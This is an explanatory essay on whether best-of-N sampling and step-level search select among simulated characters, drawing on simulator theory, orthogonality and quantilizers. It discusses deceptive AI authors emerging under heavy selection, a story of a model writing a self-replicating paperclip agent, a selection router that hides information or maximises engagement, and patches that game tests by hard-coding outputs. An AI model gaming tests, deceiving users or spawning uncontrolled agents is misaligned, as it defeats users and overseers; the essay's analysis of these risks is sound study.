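# Does choosing among a language model's samples choose among simulated characters with goals of their own?

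## Choosing among sampled outputs, and what a simulated character is

Best-of-N sampling gets better answers from a language model without changing the model. A user or program gives the model the same prompt N times, a separate scorer rates the answers, and only the highest-rated one is kept. Engineers also call this reranking, and they use it for mathematics, programming and steering a model towards answers that people prefer. A language model can write in the voices of many different people, who seem to want different things. The scorer certainly chooses among texts, but it is disputed whether it thereby chooses among characters with goals of their own. The answer bears on a well-known claim about artificial minds, that more or less any degree of intelligence can go with more or less any goal.

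A model can write 16 patches (proposed code edits) for a software bug, and a test suite can be used to choose one. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a paper on training reasoning models, describes a similar procedure. The model writes a batch of patches, plus 40 tests per bug that try to reproduce the fault. The system then ranks the patches, first by how many of the project's existing tests they still pass and then by how they do on a selection of the new ones.

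Suppose that two of the 16 patches pass every test. One repairs the faulty calculation. The other checks for the specific inputs used in the tests and returns the expected values, without fixing the calculation. A conscientious programmer might have written the first, and someone who only wanted the tests to pass might have written the second. If we keep one of them because it passed, are we choosing only a patch, or also a kind of programmer?

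### Why one prompt gives many answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the loop that turns these probabilities into text by repeatedly drawing one token at random, weighted by probability, and appending it to the text. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can give a different answer each time.

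A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of such methods, explains that the software divides the model's raw score for each token by the temperature τ before converting the scores to probabilities. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling. Suppose the model is halfway through a line of code and has three candidates for the next token, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At τ = 0.5 they become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at τ = 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As τ approaches zero, the probability of choosing the most likely token approaches 1, and 16 requests would return 16 copies of the same patch.

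Small chances of picking a less likely token add up over a long text. If a model gives its most likely token a probability of 99% at each of 300 steps, the chance that a sample uses the most likely token every time is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An early departure also affects the rest of the text, because each token depends on all the tokens before it. A patch that opens with the comment "temporary workaround" will probably implement one. A model's sampling distribution for a given prompt is the set of probabilities it assigns to every possible complete output, and each of the 16 patches is a draw from that distribution.

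### The procedure and its scorers

Best-of-N then goes as follows.

1. Fix the model, the prompt and the sampling settings.
2. Draw N complete outputs, each independently of the others.
3. Have the scorer give each output a number.
4. Return the output with the highest number and discard the rest.

Choosing among sampled outputs doesn't change the model's parameters, the numbers set by training. In *Lightweight reranking for language model generations*, Jain, Deoras and colleagues (2023) treat this as the defining difference from the other way of improving outputs, which is to train the model further.

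Choosing among samples can raise an agent's success rate. Together AI reports results for DeepSWE, a bug-fixing agent, on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software tasks. A patch counts only if the tests that exposed the bug now pass and the tests that passed before still do. A single attempt succeeded on 42.2% of tasks, averaged over 16 runs. At least one of 16 attempts succeeded on 71.0% of tasks, which is the most that choosing among those attempts could achieve. DeepSWE reached 59% with test-time scaling, which means spending extra computation on making attempts and choosing among them.

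Those numbers bracket what a scorer can do. *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* (2026), which also studies selection among patches, uses the same two reference points. Picking at random gives the single-attempt average, and a perfect picker would get every task for which the pool holds a working patch. If DeepSWE's 59% came from the same pool of 16, its selection captured a bit under three fifths of the possible gain over random picking. If all the tasks were equally hard, 16 independent tries at 42.2% would solve practically every one (1 − 0.578¹⁶ is above 0.999). In fact 29% stayed unsolved, so the model must rarely write a working patch for many of those bugs, and a scorer cannot select a patch that isn't in the pool.

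Anything that can rank texts can serve as the scorer. Welleck and colleagues describe two kinds of learned scorer. A verifier estimates the probability that an output is correct, and a reward model estimates how much people would prefer it. A person who reads 16 patches and picks the one she likes is also a scorer. For code, some scorers run the patch and others only read it. *R2E-Gym* (2025) finds that these two kinds have complementary strengths and that combining them works better than using either alone.

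Bug-fixing systems choose among candidate patches in different ways. According to *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025), Agentless removes superficial differences between its patches and picks the most common one. CodeShellAgent groups similar patches and picks the one nearest the centre of the largest group. Zencoder has another language model judge the candidates from four agents.

Even a vote rates outputs on something, namely conformity with the rest of the sample. Jain and colleagues give an example in which a model writes three programs to remove certain characters from a string. The first removes the characters but returns a list instead of a string. The second returns a string but removes nothing. The third gets both right. On each of the two properties, two of the three programs behave correctly, so the third program agrees most with the others, and a vote selects it without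 running any tests. But when several attempts converge on the same plausible wrong fix, the vote selects that fix, as *EGSS* (2026), another paper on bug-fixing agents, points out.

Learned scorers have a different weakness. They only approximate what the user wants, so with a large N the procedure tends to select outputs that they overrate. Welleck and colleagues discuss this failure as over-optimisation of the reward. Selection can still be powerful. They cite a result from AlpacaFarm, a test bed for learning from preferences, in which using a reward model to pick the best of 1,024 samples was competitive with a model trained by reinforcement learning on human feedback.

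### Scoring finished text and scoring text in progress

Best-of-N scores only finished outputs, but other methods score the text while the model is still writing it. In what Welleck and colleagues call step-level search, the model proposes several next steps of a proof or a solution, and a value function estimates how likely each partial solution is to end well. The program then drops the weak ones and has the model continue from the others. SWE-Search uses this method to fix software bugs. According to *SWE-Replay* (2026), it has a separate agent estimate the quality of unfinished attempts so that the system can abandon the unpromising ones early.

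*SWE-Replay* objects that overconfidence and poor calibration often skew the estimates used to decide which attempts to drop early. *EGSS* objects that choosing only at the end discards what an attempt revealed during debugging.

If a patch has an author in any sense, step-level scoring can shape that author partway through the text, while best-of-N can only accept or reject the author because it scores finished outputs. Under step-level scoring, the step the scorer chooses becomes part of the text from which the model continues. For example, if the scorer discards every attempt that opens with a workaround, the model then continues only texts by someone who does not open with workarounds, and whatever the opening implies about the writer will influence the steps that follow.

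### Base models, post-trained models and the characters they write

Whether a patch has an author beyond the computer that produced it depends on what a language model learns when it is trained to predict text.

Developers begin with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict how documents such as books, news articles, code and forum threads continue. The result is a base model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting text by and about people requires some model of people. They illustrate this with a story that the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed. Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a vice-president's job, not knowing that he has waited his whole career for the same job. He gives her a lukewarm reference, and her chances fade.

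Linda and David each want the job for themselves. There is no good answer to which of them the model wants promoted, because the same parameters produced both characters, and a slightly different opening would have produced a David who stepped aside.

On the simulator view, then, a text predictor is a simulator, a rule that can run many characters but is not itself one of them. A character is a simulated speaker or author with traits, beliefs and apparent aims (the literature also says "persona" or "simulacrum"). Shanahan and colleagues use "simulator" for the base model together with the sampling loop and a user interface. They hold that the simulator has no beliefs or goals of its own, not even simulated ones, while a character can appear to have them. Marks and colleagues make nearly the same distinction. They say that attributing goals to the model may be fraught, but that it is sensible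 to discuss the goals of characters such as Linda and David. Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the model to physics. He says one could call physics an agent whose goal is for things to happen according to physical law, but that doing so is uninformative.

A character need not have a name or appear in the text. Marks and colleagues note that the story of Linda and David also has an implicit author, whose intentions the model has to track along with theirs. By the same reasoning, a patch has an implicit programmer, and this programmer is the character in question when a test suite selects one patch out of 16.

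Sampling again can produce what seems to be a different character. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions about it, then gives up and asks what it was. The chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the person regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. The model's earlier answers had narrowed the range of possible objects without settling on one, and sampling the final reply picked one from those that remained. They propose that at any point in a conversation there is likewise a distribution over characters consistent with the text so far, and that each further token narrows it.

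Drawing 16 samples is equivalent to generating a reply and then regenerating it 15 times. In the game, a scorer that favoured short words would have determined the "secret object" after the fact. Applying this to goals takes a further step, because naming a different object is not the same as wanting a different thing. Shanahan and colleagues offer a vocabulary for describing behaviour. They don't claim that the network explicitly represents characters, and they leave open what happens inside it.

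Most people never use a base model. Developers first post-train it, typically on dialogues between a user and an AI, adjusting the parameters to make the replies they prefer more probable. In such dialogues, a post-trained model by default plays a character called the Assistant. Marks and colleagues describe post-training as refining the model's picture of this character while leaving the underlying arrangement of simulator and character in place. Astral Codex Ten describes the helpful Assistant and Darth Vader as masks of the same kind, with training on human feedback only making the Assistant the usual one. Marks and colleagues are less sure, and leave open whether a post-trained model contains some source of agency besides the Assistant. This matters in practice because the 16 patches in a commercial product will almost always come from a post-trained model.

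### Why best-of-N looks like an example of the orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, proposed the orthogonality thesis with some caveats. According to the thesis, intelligence and final goals vary independently, so in principle an agent at almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent aims at for its own sake. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* likens the thesis to Hume's view that reason and morality are independent, except that the thesis concerns only intelligence and goals and so assumes less about morality.

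Best-of-N seems to illustrate the orthogonality thesis. The model supplies the ability and the scorer supplies the aim, so an engineer can change the aim by replacing the scorer, without touching the model. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) also holds the outputs constant. A small model, GPT-5.4 nano, wrote eight patches for each task, and the researchers ran every selection method over the same stored patches, with the benchmark's own tests hidden from all of them. The selectors all aimed at correct patches, but the set-up doesn't require that aim. A maintainer could choose the most readable patch, and a saboteur could choose one that happens to open a security hole. One argument for orthogonality uses the same structure, with an agent built from a goal-neutral planner and a replaceable objective.

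The saboteur gets a security hole only if some sample contains one, so the scorer's goal can vary only within what the model is at all likely to write, as the DeepSWE figures already showed. A more serious difficulty is with calling the planner "neutral". If patches with security holes are what careless or malicious simulated programmers write, then the saboteur's scorer has picked a programmer whose aims suited the saboteur from a pool of them, rather than attaching a goal to a planner that had none.

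On that reading, the scorer chooses among characters. The rival reading is that it chooses among plans, and that the programmer behind each patch is a figure of speech. Post-training may also have left only one character to choose from, the Assistant. All 16 patches would then be the Assistant's work and would differ only as one person's attempts differ from day to day. Finally, simulated characters may have no goals at all, which could undercut the whole dispute. David would then have wanted that job only in the way that any character in a story wants something.

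## The view that the scorer chooses among characters

People wrote most of the text that language models learn from, and they usually wanted something, such as to sell a house or get a bug fixed. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that a model learning to predict such text can also learn to infer things about the writer. He gave GPT-3 a scene in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, the model wrote that Pat predicted both would fall at the same rate. When the prompt described Pat as new to the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expected the bowling ball to land first, and then explained the mistake.

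### Predicting text by guessing who wrote it

Andreas offers a simple model of where a body of text comes from. A writer turns up from some population, with beliefs B and desires D. Given those, the writer forms an intention I to communicate something, and then produces a text U that carries it out. The probability of a text is therefore

p(U) = Σ p(B, D) · p(I | B, D) · p(U | I),

summed over every combination of B, D and I. The training data contain only the texts, and a language model is a smoothed version of p(U). He makes two claims about such models. While predicting, they sometimes form rough, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote the text so far. Those representations then affect what the model writes next, much as a person's intentions affect what the person says.

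In the basic form of the character view, a sampled patch is a draw from p(U), and some beliefs and desires make that patch much more likely than others do. If we keep the patch with the best score, we also change which beliefs and desires probably lie behind it.

Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe a set of statements A, a third believe a different set B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article is a list of ten statements by one author. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles without labelling their authors. Of the articles the network then generated, 31% fitted an A-author, 33% fitted a B-author, and 36% fitted only an author who believes everything. A simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When he set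 the starting state to the average for A-articles, the network wrote like an A-author 89% of the time.

He didn't add a scorer, but we can work out what one would do. Suppose that A and B are equally large and don't overlap, and that the scorer checks only the first statement of each article and passes the article if that statement is from A. Every article by an A-author passes, half of those by believers in everything pass, and none by B-authors do. So an article that passes has an A-author with probability 2/3 and a believer in everything with probability 1/3. Any later statement in it then belongs to A with probability 5/6, compared with 1/2 in an unselected article, because selecting on the first statement also makes an A-author more likely.

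Andreas admits that real models don't infer a writer's state so cleanly. One of his examples is a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. The activation of a single unit predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable, and fixing that unit at an extreme value made the network write glowing or scathing reviews. So the network represented something about the reviewer and used it, but what it represented was an opinion of a product, which is very different from a goal.

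### Truthful and untruthful writers

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, look at truthfulness as a trait of groups of writers rather than of individuals. They hypothesize that truthful sources resemble one another in style and in the facts they agree on, so a model can learn "truthful writer" as a type and write as that type even on topics where it has no particular source to copy.

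Their evidence from a real model comes from testing Alpaca, an instruction-following model, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Fine-tuning Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions raised its truthfulness on factually unrelated ones from 39% to 74%, and fine-tuning on untruthful answers cut it to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia questions didn't help. But a model could exploit surface patterns in TruthfulQA, and Joshi and colleagues note that "no" is often the right answer. The effect of untruthful training held up better on a second set of misconceptions, where human judges saw truthfulness fall from 54% to 31%. Truthful training raised it only to 59%, well within the margin of error.

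The researchers then built a small arithmetic world in which they could control who the writers were. Each operator has a true meaning and a false one, so "3 op 2" might truly equal 5 (addition) and falsely equal 1 (subtraction). Every equation is labeled with its writer. Truthful writers use the true meaning 80 to 100% of the time, and untruthful writers use it at most 20% of the time. The researchers trained a small transformer on equations by seven writers, A to G, but left out all equations by D, E, F and G that used the fourth operator. When tested on that operator, the model predicted true answers from G, who had been truthful on the other three operators, and false answers from D, who had been untruthful on them.

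This worked only when A and B were consistently truthful and C was consistently untruthful. In a second data set, A, B and C each told the truth about two operators, with little overlap, and the clear pattern disappeared. So a model can infer a writer's unseen habits from the seen ones if those habits go together in the training data. Likewise, a scorer that rewards one trait would also select for another through the character only if the two traits go together in the training data.

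In the tests by Joshi and colleagues, the model also seems to work out both the true and the false answer and then use the one that suits the writer, rather than first settle on a type of writer and then compute that writer's answer. Just before the model answered, simple classifiers could recover the true answer from its internal state about 92% of the time or more, and the false answer 79 to 96% of the time, whoever the writer was. Classifiers for an unrelated operation's answer were right less than 50% of the time. If larger models do the same, which Joshi and colleagues didn't test, the characters in a pool of samples would share one body of knowledge and differ in how they use it.

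Applying this to best-of-N sampling raises a problem. In the arithmetic world, the writer's label is in the prompt that all N samples share, so a scorer would have no writers to choose among. Something similar may hold for real questions. A classifier that saw only Alpaca's processing of the question, before it had answered, could predict better than chance whether the answer would be truthful (its F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, peaked at about 65%). To the extent that the question already determines the type of writer, resampling the answer won't change it, and the scorer can choose only among characters that are still possible given the prompt.

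### One predictor, many agents

According to the simulator view, one network can simulate several characters. Shanahan and colleagues credit this view to the pseudonymous writer janus (2022), who contrasted it with an older way of thinking about AI that treats the trained system and the agent that acts as the same thing. They are the same for a program that learned to win at a game, but they are different in a text predictor, as when one network wrote both Linda and David.

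Janus compares a network to the laws of physics, and the characters it simulates to two students who sit the same exam. If one student fails, that is evidence about what the student knows, not about the laws of physics, even though those laws governed every movement of the student's pen. In the same way, a patch that games the tests is evidence about the programmer implied by that patch, and much weaker evidence about the network. Janus goes further and holds that a predictor can simulate agents with any aims, up to the limits of its own ability. If that's right, a single network could give a scorer very different agents to choose from.

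Janus thinks the character writing an answer can change partway through, so it is too static to say that the prompt and some luck pick one character who writes the whole answer. Each token depends on the text before it, so whoever is "writing" at one moment helps determine who is writing at the next. For example, a patch can begin as the work of a careful programmer, pass through a hurried comment, and end as the work of a careless programmer. On this account, best-of-N chooses a succession of characters, which may or may not amount to one person.

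Shanahan and colleagues make the same correction by arguing that a dialogue agent is closer to a performer in improvisational theatre than to an actor who has studied a scripted part. They picture the possible continuations of a text as a tree. Drawing a token means taking one branch, and a user with the right software can go back and take another. In their game of 20 questions, regenerating the last reply amounted to going back one branch, and a different "secret" object could appear at the end of the new one.

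They mention an exception, in which the chatbot writes the object down at the start in a hidden note to itself. Because the note would be part of the text, regenerating the last reply should give the same object each time. So for selection, it matters where the samples branch off. If each of 16 attempts at a bug begins with its own plan, the implied programmer can differ from plan to plan. If all 16 continue from one shared plan, that plan has settled much of the character before any scoring.

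### What more samples reach

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) applies all this most directly to selection. A quantilizer is Jessica Taylor's design for a cautious software agent. *New paper* (MIRI, 2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the design, explains that an agent that simply maximises its objective, if told to win money on the stock market, would do so regardless of whether it caused a crash. A quantilizer instead starts with a base distribution of actions that we consider normal, ranks those actions, and picks at random from the top fraction q of that distribution. With q = 0.1 it picks from the best 10%, and as q shrinks towards zero it becomes a maximiser.

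Jermyn then reasons as follows.

1. A quantilizer needs a base distribution that we trust, and nobody knows how to write one down. But we could train a model on human text and prompt it with the words of a good person who is about to describe how they will do the task.
2. To quantilize, draw several samples and return the best. This is best-of-N sampling, and more samples correspond to a smaller q. (The best of 16 falls, on average, in the top 1/17 of the distribution.)
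3. With one sample, we get what a random decent person would do. That person is very unlikely to take over the world and also very unlikely to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry, because both are rare in the base distribution.
4. We can ask in the prompt for an extremely capable person. This gives better work and somewhat more risk, since a brilliant biologist may invent something with terrible side effects.
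5. With many samples, we reach biologists more able than any who are likely to exist. We may also get the same biologist on the best day of their life, or a deceptive AI that is pretending to be an able and well-meaning human biologist.

The danger grows because the authors become both more powerful and less typical of the good people the prompt described, so that sooner or later one of them isn't human. Jermyn concludes that quantilizing gives little advantage over the underlying model. Any power it adds also adds danger, and it takes a lot of computation, because each doubling of the number of samples adds only about one bit of selection.

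The biologist on their best day is an awkward case for the character view, though. The same person has had a better insight, so a scorer that picks this sample has picked a plan rather than a different character. The argument doesn't establish how often a high score comes from a better author and how often from the same author on a better day. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) calls it implausible that a large model simulates only a single author, because what people write depends heavily on their surroundings, so the model has to predict some of those too. A patch might therefore score well because, in the situation it implies, the programmer had a week to spend on the bug, in which case the scorer has chosen the circumstances.

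A commenter replied to Jermyn that the statistical trade-off in the number of samples matters less than whether the training distribution was safe to begin with. Even a single sample is risky if deceptive authors are common in that distribution, but a few dozen samples will hardly ever turn one up if they are practically absent.

Hubinger and colleagues point out that if each sample independently has a probability p of coming from a deceptive author, we can draw only about 1/p samples before we should expect to meet one. If p is one in a thousand, 16 samples have a 1.6% chance of including one from a deceptive author, and 1,024 samples have a 64% chance. The scorer may not pick that sample, but an author who is both capable of getting a high score and intent on it is more likely to be picked, though drawing N samples can multiply a rare author's chance of being picked by at most N.

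The samples' authors may also not be independent of one another. Suppose the model predicts that only an AI could have written the kind of text we want, but we don't know this. Hubinger and colleagues observe that in such a case either every sample has an AI author or none does, so drawing more samples doesn't change whether the author is an AI. The scorer would then be choosing among attempts by a single author that nobody intended to consult.

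### When the likeliest author is a machine

Hubinger and colleagues argue that as AI systems improve, a model predicting who could have produced a very strong piece of work should increasingly predict an AI. They give the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess, which you would have assumed was played by two great human players if you had seen the record in 1990, but by a computer if you had seen it in 2022.

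They gave a small example in which GPT-3.5 wrote a bland article about the future of AI. When they then asked it to predict who had written the article, it answered that an AI writer had. When they asked at the top of the page, before any of the article existed, it named someone called Sophia. The article's text may have changed the answer, although they acknowledge other explanations. Developers had already fine-tuned the model to follow instructions, which might have inclined it to call itself an AI, and a line about authorship at the end of an article may itself suggest that a machine wrote it.

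They worry most about requests for work that no human is likely to produce. Let p be the probability the model assigns to a hostile superintelligent AI already existing, and h the probability it assigns to humans producing the requested work. Assume that such an AI could produce whatever we asked for. If h is lower than p, the hostile AI is the more likely author. Humans might be that unlikely to finish a full solution to AI safety by next year. This matters even if the model isn't superintelligent, because its prediction of what such an AI would write could still be manipulative.

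A scorer can produce the same shift. Hubinger and colleagues use "conditioning" to mean any way of narrowing what the model would have produced, including fine-tuning, and keeping only high-scoring samples is one such way. Prompting for brilliance changes which authors the model draws from, while a scorer discards the authors who weren't brilliant after the samples are drawn. The scorer can therefore choose only among the authors that appear in N draws.

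The argument is weak for ordinary bug fixes. Thousands of people can repair a faulty calculation, so h is large and a working patch can be explained without an exotic author. The argument also assumes that the model is still predicting what might appear in its training data. Hubinger and colleagues are unsure whether this is true of models further trained on human feedback. According to the persona selection model, such training makes one character, the Assistant, the usual author.

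### Scoring the text before it is finished

Step-level search, which scores a text while the model is still writing it, gives the scorer much more influence over the author. Suppose a patch takes ten steps, and at each step the program draws four candidates and keeps the best. This generates as much text as best-of-4, which chooses among four complete patches. But best-of-4 can make a particular patch at most four times as likely, while the step-level search can make it up to 4¹⁰ (about a million) times as likely. If rare authors are the danger, step-level search can reach them with far less generated text.

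Hubinger and colleagues make a related point about having a model predict a year of research and then feeding the result back in as the starting point for another year. A year's worth of research is less likely to appear overnight than over a year, so the improbability compounds with every round, and the hypothesis that a powerful AI produced the research becomes more likely.

A scorer that acts on the first line of a text can fix the character, because the simulated author is still mostly undetermined at that point. Andreas notes that a model starts out uncommitted to any set of beliefs, and that information about the speaker enters token by token. In his example, a sentence starts "The best evidence that rutabagas are" and happens to continue with "sentient". The model then has to predict the words of someone who believes that root vegetables have feelings, along with whatever else such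 a person believes.

Scoring at several points can also combine characters. In the encyclopedia example, the scorer could pick a first statement from A and then look for a second from B. After the A-statement, the probability that the author believes everything is 1/3, so the next statement comes from B with probability 1/6. Among 16 candidates, there will be at least one B-statement about 95% of the time. Once the scorer picks one, only an author who believes everything, contradictions included, fits the text, even though the scorer selected the two statements separately and never selected for such an author.

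Real patches can plausibly continue in more ways. If the scorer prefers a bold redesign at the start and cautious edits later, the model might continue as a programmer who became more cautious, or as though a second person had taken over the file. Both happen in real code. The model is probably less likely to switch to a different author when the earlier text pointed strongly to the first.

### Texts without an author and authors without a model in life

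Some text has no agent behind it. Andreas grants that training data include the output of automated processes and things that people wrote with no particular intention. A model that fills in the year in a timestamp is reporting a fact, and the timestamp doesn't express anyone's goals. Such text is common in programming, where tools generate whole files of version numbers. If two samples differ only in text of this kind, a scorer that prefers one of them hasn't chosen between characters.

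Models also write things that no coherent person could have written. In one of Andreas's samples from GPT-3, the narrator never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, yet their mother always made it for them when they were a child. A scorer that rewards touching stories might well pick this sample. Andreas reasonably treats such errors as failures to model an author's intention, but this means that the character view describes a model only where it succeeds in modeling that intention.

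A deeper version of the worry is that a language model may solve a problem with machinery that belongs to no character and then write up the solution in some character's manner, much as an actor in a period film researches the period and plans a difficult scene as an actor, not as the character. The arithmetic model fits this description rather well, since it worked out both answers whoever was writing. But the writer still determined which answer appeared. The view is useful if the features of a text fit together as one person's would, so that reading the first half tells us something about the second half that we couldn't have learned from the task alone. This is true of the encyclopedia but not of the timestamps.

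The other objection is that the chosen author may be a blend who resembles nobody in the training data. Current models know about more subjects than any living person, so a patch that draws on three obscure specialities may imply a programmer who has never existed. Smoothing has the same effect, because a model that fills the gaps between the texts it has seen also fills the gaps between their writers. Jermyn himself says that his most able biologists are unlikely to exist.

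A character doesn't need a counterpart in life, so the view can still be right, but it becomes harder to predict what the character will do. Jermyn's claim that one sample is about as safe as a decent person depends on the author being like the people we know. The arithmetic experiment by Joshi and colleagues shows how this can go wrong. In the data set where writers weren't grouped by truthfulness, the model had to base its predictions about each new writer on their resemblance to the old ones. G, the most truthful of the new writers, most resembled one who happened to be wrong about the fourth operator, so the model predicted that G would get it wrong too.

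## The view that the scorer chooses among plans

On the plan view, the scorer in best-of-N sampling compares what the outputs do, so the system's goal comes from the scorer, and the simulated programmer behind a patch makes little difference to what we get. A test suite, for example, runs a patch without any information about who might have written it. If a conscientious programmer and a con artist happened to write the same code, the two patches would do the same thing when installed.

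### One model, many scorers

Most research on choosing among outputs assumes the plan view, treating the language model as a source of candidates and the scorer as a replaceable part. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), for example, tests how well reward models capture individual users' preferences. One language model writes 16 answers to each prompt, a reward model picks one, and a separate language model grades the pick against criteria written for the user. The researchers repeat this with different reward models and attribute any difference in the grades to the reward models, because the model that writes the answers stays the same.

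*Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) lets a user change the goal while the system is running. The language model stays frozen, and separate scorers plug into it. The user sets weights for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that add up to 1, so with (1, 0, 0) only helpfulness counts. Different reward models have no common scale, and a scorer that ranges from 0 to 100 would outweigh one that ranges from 0 to 1. The system therefore rescales each scorer's ratings within the batch of candidates before combining them.

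The scorer can be quite simple. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) controls whether a text sounds positive or negative with a scorer of only 66 million parameters, trained on film reviews. For mathematics, it uses a scorer with 7 billion parameters, trained to spot errors in reasoning.

Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, write the separation between model and goal into a formula. The distribution they want over answers y to a prompt x is

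π(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) · exp(r(y, x) / β),

where p is the model's sampling distribution, r is the reward, and β sets how much the reward counts. With β = 1, one extra point of reward makes an answer about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others. (Under strong assumptions, best-of-N roughly approximates such a distribution.) To change the goal, we replace r and leave p alone.

None of this shows that p is free of goals, because on Andreas's account a new r also changes which authors are likely. So the plan view still needs an argument that the author matters little once we choose a plan for its results.

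### A dangerous plan from a harmless author

The pseudonymous writer Veedrac gives such an argument as a story in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022). The model in the story predicts text and has no goals or memory. For each piece of text it produces, it can do about as much thinking as a person does in ten seconds.

A user asks this model for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it names two online shops. When the user asks for a better way, the model replies with a short program that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs all the code.

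Veedrac explains this without giving the model a hidden motive. The model only had to recognise that language models can write simple programs, and that the helpful assistant it was imitating would know this too. But the program has a stated goal and a routine for pursuing it, so anyone who runs it has started something that behaves like an agent. In the worst version of the story, its copies begin to rewrite and coordinate one another, until they form a self-improving system whose goal is to get paperclips. Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from being very good at general tasks, because that makes dangerous plans available, including creating an agent as an effective way to get lots of paperclips.

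The story has no scorer, but the request for "a better way" similarly favors some plans over others. Suppose we draw 16 answers and keep the one that we expect to yield the most paperclips. Fifteen recommend shops and one contains the program, so we keep the program. The character who wrote it may be just as helpful and well-meaning as those who recommended shops. Jermyn worried that with enough samples we would eventually draw a deceptive AI posing as a human biologist, but if Veedrac is right, a sincere biologist could also be dangerous.

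The argument depends on the most effective answer being dangerous. That's plausible for an open-ended request like "as many paperclips as possible", but much less so for a request to fix a faulty calculation, where the most effective patch corrects it. The argument also depends on the program working, and Veedrac grants that it might crash or merely place a lot of annoying orders.

In the story's main version, the user reads the program and decides not to run it. Veedrac acknowledges that this would be harder if an intelligent agent were trying to get the user to run it. I think this is an important concession to the character view. Two authors might propose the same program, one explaining what it does and the other calling it a harmless price checker. If a person decides whether to act on the output, the author's character can affect that decision even when the plan is the same.

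### A goal that no candidate has

Marks and colleagues describe a way for a system to have a goal that none of its characters has. They suggest that if a developer trains an assistant to maximise user engagement, the model might learn to do the following.

1. Maintain a repertoire of Assistant characters with different personalities and interests.
2. Keep estimating the probability that the user is getting bored.
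3. When that probability gets high enough, switch to another character.

They call this mechanism a router. One character might love football and another philosophy, and neither needs to care whether the user stays. The system still pursues engagement, because the router keeps whichever character engages the user.

A scorer over samples has the same structure. Suppose a chatbot company draws 16 replies at every turn and sends the one most likely to keep the user in the conversation. That reply might be a joke at one turn, a provocative opinion at the next, and an unfinished story at the one after. If an average reply keeps the user with probability 80% and the chosen reply with probability 95%, about 1% of users would remain after twenty turns without selection, and about 36% with it. We could read all the candidate replies and find no character who was trying to keep users in the conversation.

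The same thing can happen with deception. In another example from Marks and colleagues, a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developer trains it to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob is telling the truth when he says he doesn't know, so the system hides the information although no character lies. A scorer that penalised any mention of the Olympics could have the same effect by discarding Alice's answers and keeping Bob's.

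Marks and colleagues give three reasons why a router's agency would be limited, but not all of them apply to scorers. First, they expect a router to be unsophisticated compared with the characters, but a scorer can be a large model or a human expert. Second, they expect a router's goal to be predictable from its training, because such a simple mechanism may not work in unfamiliar situations. A scorer's goal may be even easier to predict if someone wrote it down as a test suite, but not if the scorer is a learned reward model. Third, a router can't drop the characters altogether, so at any moment the assistant still behaves like one of them. This also holds for best-of-N, which returns a whole text as the model wrote it.

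Whether such a system has a goal depends on what we mean by having one. Marks and colleagues define agency, roughly, as having preferences about the future, reasoning about consequences, and acting to bring about the preferred outcome. They call a router's agency ambiguous. With best-of-N, the scorer supplies something like a preference and the candidates supply whatever reasoning there is, so the combination can fit the definition even if neither part does alone.

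But the router case supports only half of the plan view. It shows that the whole system's goal can come from the selection, but not that the things selected are mere plans. A router chooses among characters, and when it picks the football fan, the user still hears that character's opinions about football.

### Better play than any single author's

If a model can produce better work than any of its sources could, it becomes harder to say whose work we have chosen. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this possibility with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained small transformers on the written moves of games from the website Lichess between players below a maximum rating, without giving the models the ratings or the rules. They then measured each model's strength in 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

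Near temperature zero, the model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 and the one trained only on games by players rated up to 1300 both played at around 1500. The paper elsewhere gives the first model's rating as about 1450. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 played no better than those players.

To see how a model can outplay everyone it learned from, suppose ten players face the same position. Four find the best move, and the other six make six different mistakes. At temperature 1, a model that imitates them perfectly plays the best move 40% of the time. It is then only as good as the average player, and Zhang and colleagues prove that such a model can't beat the best player if each move is equally likely to come from any of the players. Near temperature zero, the model always plays the most common move, as if the players had voted, and here that move is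 the best one.

Lowering the temperature raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Voting seems to help most when a weak player might blunder. It also depends on players making different mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model didn't improve because the moves in its training data were less varied in common positions.

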